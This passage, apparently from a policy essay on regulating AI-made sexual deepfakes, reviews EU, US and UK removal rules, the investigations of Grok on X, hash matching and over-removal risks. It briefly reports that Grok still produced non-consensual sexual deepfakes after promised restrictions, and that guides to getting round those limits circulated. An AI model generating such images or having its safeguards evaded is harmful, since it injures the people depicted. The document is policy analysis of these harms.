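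The DSA also relies on "trusted flaggers", independent organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. In March 2026, six member states still had none, according to Henkemeier and Goodger. Digital Watch's *EU faces challenges in curbing digital abuse against women* notes that the Commission is planning guidelines on prioritising flaggers' reports of online violence against women.

### The 48-hour rules

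In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. Britain passed a similar rule in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The British duty applies to services where users share content with each other, and individuals can face criminal liability for failing to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

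Shultz and colleagues write that both countries "now require" removal within 48 hours, but this may be premature for Britain. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked some provisions as not yet in force, so the duty may not yet bind platforms even though Parliament has approved it.

Their main point about the EU is correct. The DSA requires a host to decide on a report in a "timely" manner but sets no fixed number of hours, and the AI Act amendment doesn't add one. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to tell someone what it has done about a deletion request, which is far too long for an image that can spread in an afternoon.

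A fixed deadline makes failure easy to prove, because if an image is still online on the third day, the regulator doesn't have to argue about what "timely" means. But the deadline begins only when somebody reports the image, and many victims don't know that images of them exist. Operators of sites dedicated to abuse may also ignore the rule, especially if they are anonymous and based abroad. There seems to be no published test yet of whether either law has made removal faster. Repeating the Michigan experiment would be a good way to start testing this.

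In a review that began on 9 September, Britain's regulator is also looking at how platforms use hash matching, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). With this method, a platform stores a digital fingerprint of a known abusive image and blocks later copies that match, without needing a new report each time. This should help against reposting, but not against new deepfakes of the same woman, which have different fingerprints and are very easy to make with AI.

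### Official action over Grok

The European Commission opened a DSA investigation into Grok on X in January 2026. It had produced no outcome by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a critical test of the law.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance, found that none of the company's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its platform. One of the reports classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included it. The DSA also requires an assessment before a platform launches a function that is likely to have a critical impact on such risks, so X should have assessed the photo-editing feature even though it did not exist when the reports were written.

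In late 2025, the EU fined X €120 million under the DSA over its blue checkmarks and other transparency failings, not over Grok. X has challenged the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The investigation behind the fine took about two years, so a Grok decision in 2027 would not be unusually late.

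In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation covers the spread of images on X but not xAI, because the law limits Ofcom's power over images that standalone chatbots create (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). The investigation remains open, but Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

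The restrictions X and xAI announced in January have only partly worked. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired journalists still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting round the limits were also publicly available. In a stock market filing, SpaceX, Grok's parent company, put its legal risks from the chatbot at more than €460 million. That is nearly four times the EU's fine on X, which suggests that lawsuits and investigations can give a company a financial reason to change before a regulator reaches a decision.

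Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer while the EU leaves existing ones unenforced. That is a fair criticism of the DSA investigation, but the new ban does fill a real gap, provided the AI Office enforces it. The DSA puts duties on X as a platform, while the ban applies to the AI system itself, including Grok's separate app and website. The July amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as xAI did with Grok.

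### Acting before an image exists

Shultz and colleagues object that EU rules mostly apply after the harm is done, rely on victims to find the images, and are weakest for small sites. They want to impose duties on the businesses that nudification app makers depend on: app stores, payment companies, web hosts and firms that register internet addresses. One of their models is the British offence of "failure to prevent", under which a company is liable for certain crimes committed for its benefit unless it had reasonable procedures to stop them. Shultz also proposes that platforms accept advertisements only from verified businesses in the countries they target.

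The main argument for acting earlier is that a single app can produce thousands of images, and removing them one at a time takes victims and platforms far more effort than making them takes users. An app that can't take payments or appear in an app store will lose many casual users. Determined users can still run a free image model on their own computer, without involving an app store, bank or host. Earlier action would therefore probably reduce the number of people who make such images, but do less to stop those who are skilled and persistent.

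The amendment already covers part of what Shultz and colleagues ask for. They want the ban to include misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The ban applies to these models if they can produce sexual deepfakes without significant technical changes and their developers took no reasonable precautions. It is less certain that the ban covers gateway pages, because it applies to supplying or using an AI system, and someone who only links to one may be doing neither.

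Some objections concern free expression, and lawmakers accept in the European Union regulation that the ban interferes with it and with the freedom to run a business. They justify the ban by its narrow scope, which excludes cartoons, invented people and images made with consent. This is a strong defence of the ban but a weaker one of fast removal, because a moderator who sees a nude picture often can't tell whether it is real, who it shows or whether that person agreed.

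A platform might receive 1,000 reports in two days, 50 of them about lawful pictures, and have enough staff to check only 300. If it faced a fine for leaving up an abusive image but no penalty for removing a lawful one, its safest choice would be to delete the pictures in the other 700 reports without looking, including about 35 lawful ones (0.05 × 700). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, raised a similar objection to the Take It Down Act, warning that people could use false reports to censor lawful material. In the EU, the DSA offers some protection by giving users the right to an explanation and to complain about a removal.

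Payment companies and web hosts may act even more bluntly, because they rarely see individual images and their simplest option is to drop a whole business. In July 2025, the game shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, after pressure from payment companies. Limiting duties to apps whose main purpose is abuse would reduce the risk to lawful content, but sellers could then describe their products as harmless face-swap or try-on tools.

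Compliance also costs money, and a small forum can't staff a complaints desk every weekend as easily as Meta can. If both face the same deadline, the forum may close its image section or rely on automatic filters that make more mistakes. Exempting small services would avoid this but also exempt most of the sites in the MEP audit. It might be better to base the rules on a site's purpose, with strict duties for sites that specialise in sexual images of real people, whatever their size, and simpler ones for small general forums.
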